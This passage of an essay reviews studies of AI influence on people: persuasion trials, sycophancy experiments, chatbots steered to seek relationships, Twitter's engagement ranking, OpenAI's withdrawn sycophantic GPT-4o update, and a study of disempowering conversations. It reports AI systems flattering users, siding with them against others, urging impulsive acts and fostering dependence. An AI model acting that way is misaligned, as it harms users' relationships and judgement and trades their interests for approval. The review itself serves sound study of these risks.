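That is reassuring about single conversations, but less so about an AI that Ana talks to every day. Suppose the effect fades at a constant rate from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, or by about 17% a month. If Ana had one such conversation a month, and each added 12.9 points, her opinion would level off about 74 points above where it began. The real figure would surely be much lower, because people who already agree have less room to move. But an AI with total control could keep renewing the effect before it wore off.

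In the last of the experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

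It isn't clear that anyone's values changed, even on the day. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves. Someone who already cared about children and learned that a few pence would help them was acting on an old value with new information. Someone else could have given the same amount because the AI wore them down.

Deliberate persuasion can also do people good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a chatbot talked with each participant and argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This is the opposite of what the AI does to Bob, and it worked mainly by giving people evidence. This kind of influence is probably the easiest for a defender of the claim to accept, since hardly anyone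 wants to be wrong about the facts.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, influences people without anyone intending it to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models, when giving advice, endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. It also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post used, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

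In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

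Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her brother and cares more about him than about winning the argument. If she rated both chatbots, she would give the higher score to the one that made a reconciliation less likely, and an AI trained on her scores would learn to serve her worse. This is a good reason not to use satisfaction to measure whether an AI serves someone's values. The trial doesn't show that people's values changed, though. They became less willing to apologise, but they may have cared about the other person as much as ever.

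It's also unclear which chatbot caused the difference, because Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. It's possible that the critical chatbot made people more apologetic and the supportive one changed little. All measurements came from a single session, so the experiments can't show whether either effect lasted.

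In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They asked some participants to discuss personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and gave the rest no chatbot. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those who used the agreeable chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Those who used the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70.

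Whom to turn to for advice is a preference, so this is better evidence than a change of opinion about one quarrel. But the effects are small, and several other effects one might have feared did not appear. People with the agreeable chatbot spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less willing to admit that they could be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral chatbot did. This makes it more likely that the criticism caused some of the difference in the experiments with the critical chatbot.

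People may also choose this kind of influence. When 500 participants tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity. Asking Ana which AI she would like is therefore a weak safeguard if she answers when she is tired and wants sympathy.

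### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and in some addictions people want what they don't like. Parfit's imaginary drug gives its users a craving every morning but no pleasure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a much milder version of this in people who talk to chatbots.

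The researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal activity along a continuous scale to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. At one end it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

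At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were also sadder when conversations ended, which is a sign of wanting more. This gap averaged 6 points over the month and, unlike the engagement gap, tended to grow. After four weeks, these users were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial inclination. People who had only one conversation showed no such difference a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

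Averages could hide how individuals changed, so Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's liking and wanting. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

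A month of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. These versions improved people's mood a little right after each conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks, and users did not find them any more helpful than the other versions. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations also made little difference to most results, so users apparently did not become attached because the chatbot had more information about them.

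This trial comes closest to showing an AI creating a preference that it can then satisfy. How bad that is depends on the standard. A desire theorist who counts every fulfilled desire would credit the chatbot for both creating the wish for company and fulfilling it. A hedonist would point out that people enjoyed the chatbot less over time. On a theory based on values, it depends on whether people approved of the new wish, which a higher score for wanting AI companionship doesn't show. The final measurements came at the end of the four weeks, so they also don't show how long the wish lasted without the chatbot.

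The researchers set the chatbot to seek relationships, but nobody trained it to make people want AI companionship. The change in what people wanted was a side effect, and a company could produce it without meaning to. Attachment was strongest at a moderate relationship-seeking setting. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was not far below that setting.

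None of these trials gave people an AI designed to help with a goal they had set themselves. Researchers could have asked participants what they wanted to do more of, and had some of them plan their evenings with a chatbot. They might then have found that a system much simpler than the one in the claim could get Ana from two evenings of practice to four. The trials were designed mostly to detect persuasion and dependence, so they don't show that AI's influence on people is mostly bad.

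### Products that people already use

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by how likely people were to react to them. They asked users about tweets the algorithm had picked for them and tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed people more posts that were angry and hostile to the other political side, and these posts made readers feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

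This is Ana's problem with films across a whole network. The algorithm followed what people reacted to, which differed from what they said they wanted to see. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, users saw less anger and hostility, but they may also have seen less from people who disagreed with them. The audit measured satisfaction and immediate feelings. It is good evidence that Twitter served its users' stated preferences badly, but it didn't follow people long enough to show that Twitter had changed those preferences.

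A clearer case of a product going wrong is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

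According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings and too little to how users' preferences develop over time. This is roughly what one would expect from the experiments with simulated ratings, but it happened unintentionally in a real product. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, because removing sycophancy altogether would probably mean changing how companies develop and train their models.

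The withdrawal is partly good news, since people complained and the company responded within days. But the flattery was easy to spot because it was in everybody's conversations. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users most likely to reward it, far fewer people would have complained. The episode also ended quickly and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many people changed their plans or beliefs, or for how long.

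*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, covers far more ordinary conversations than any trial. The researchers used AI systems to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", in which someone comes to hold distorted beliefs, adopts value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or acts against their own values. Severe potential for any of these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300. Signs of actual harm were rarer still.

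At Claude's rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried hardly any of this risk, while conversations about relationships and personal life carried much more. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment was more common where such signs appeared. The data can't show how far Claude caused the harm, since people already in difficulty may seek out such conversations.

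Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This fits the sycophancy trials, and a company that trains its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to influence anyone. The ratings also come too early to test values well. If Claude told Ana that she wasn't really a musician, she might thank it for its honesty and give it a thumbs-up, and the transcript would end before she decided whether to sell the violin.
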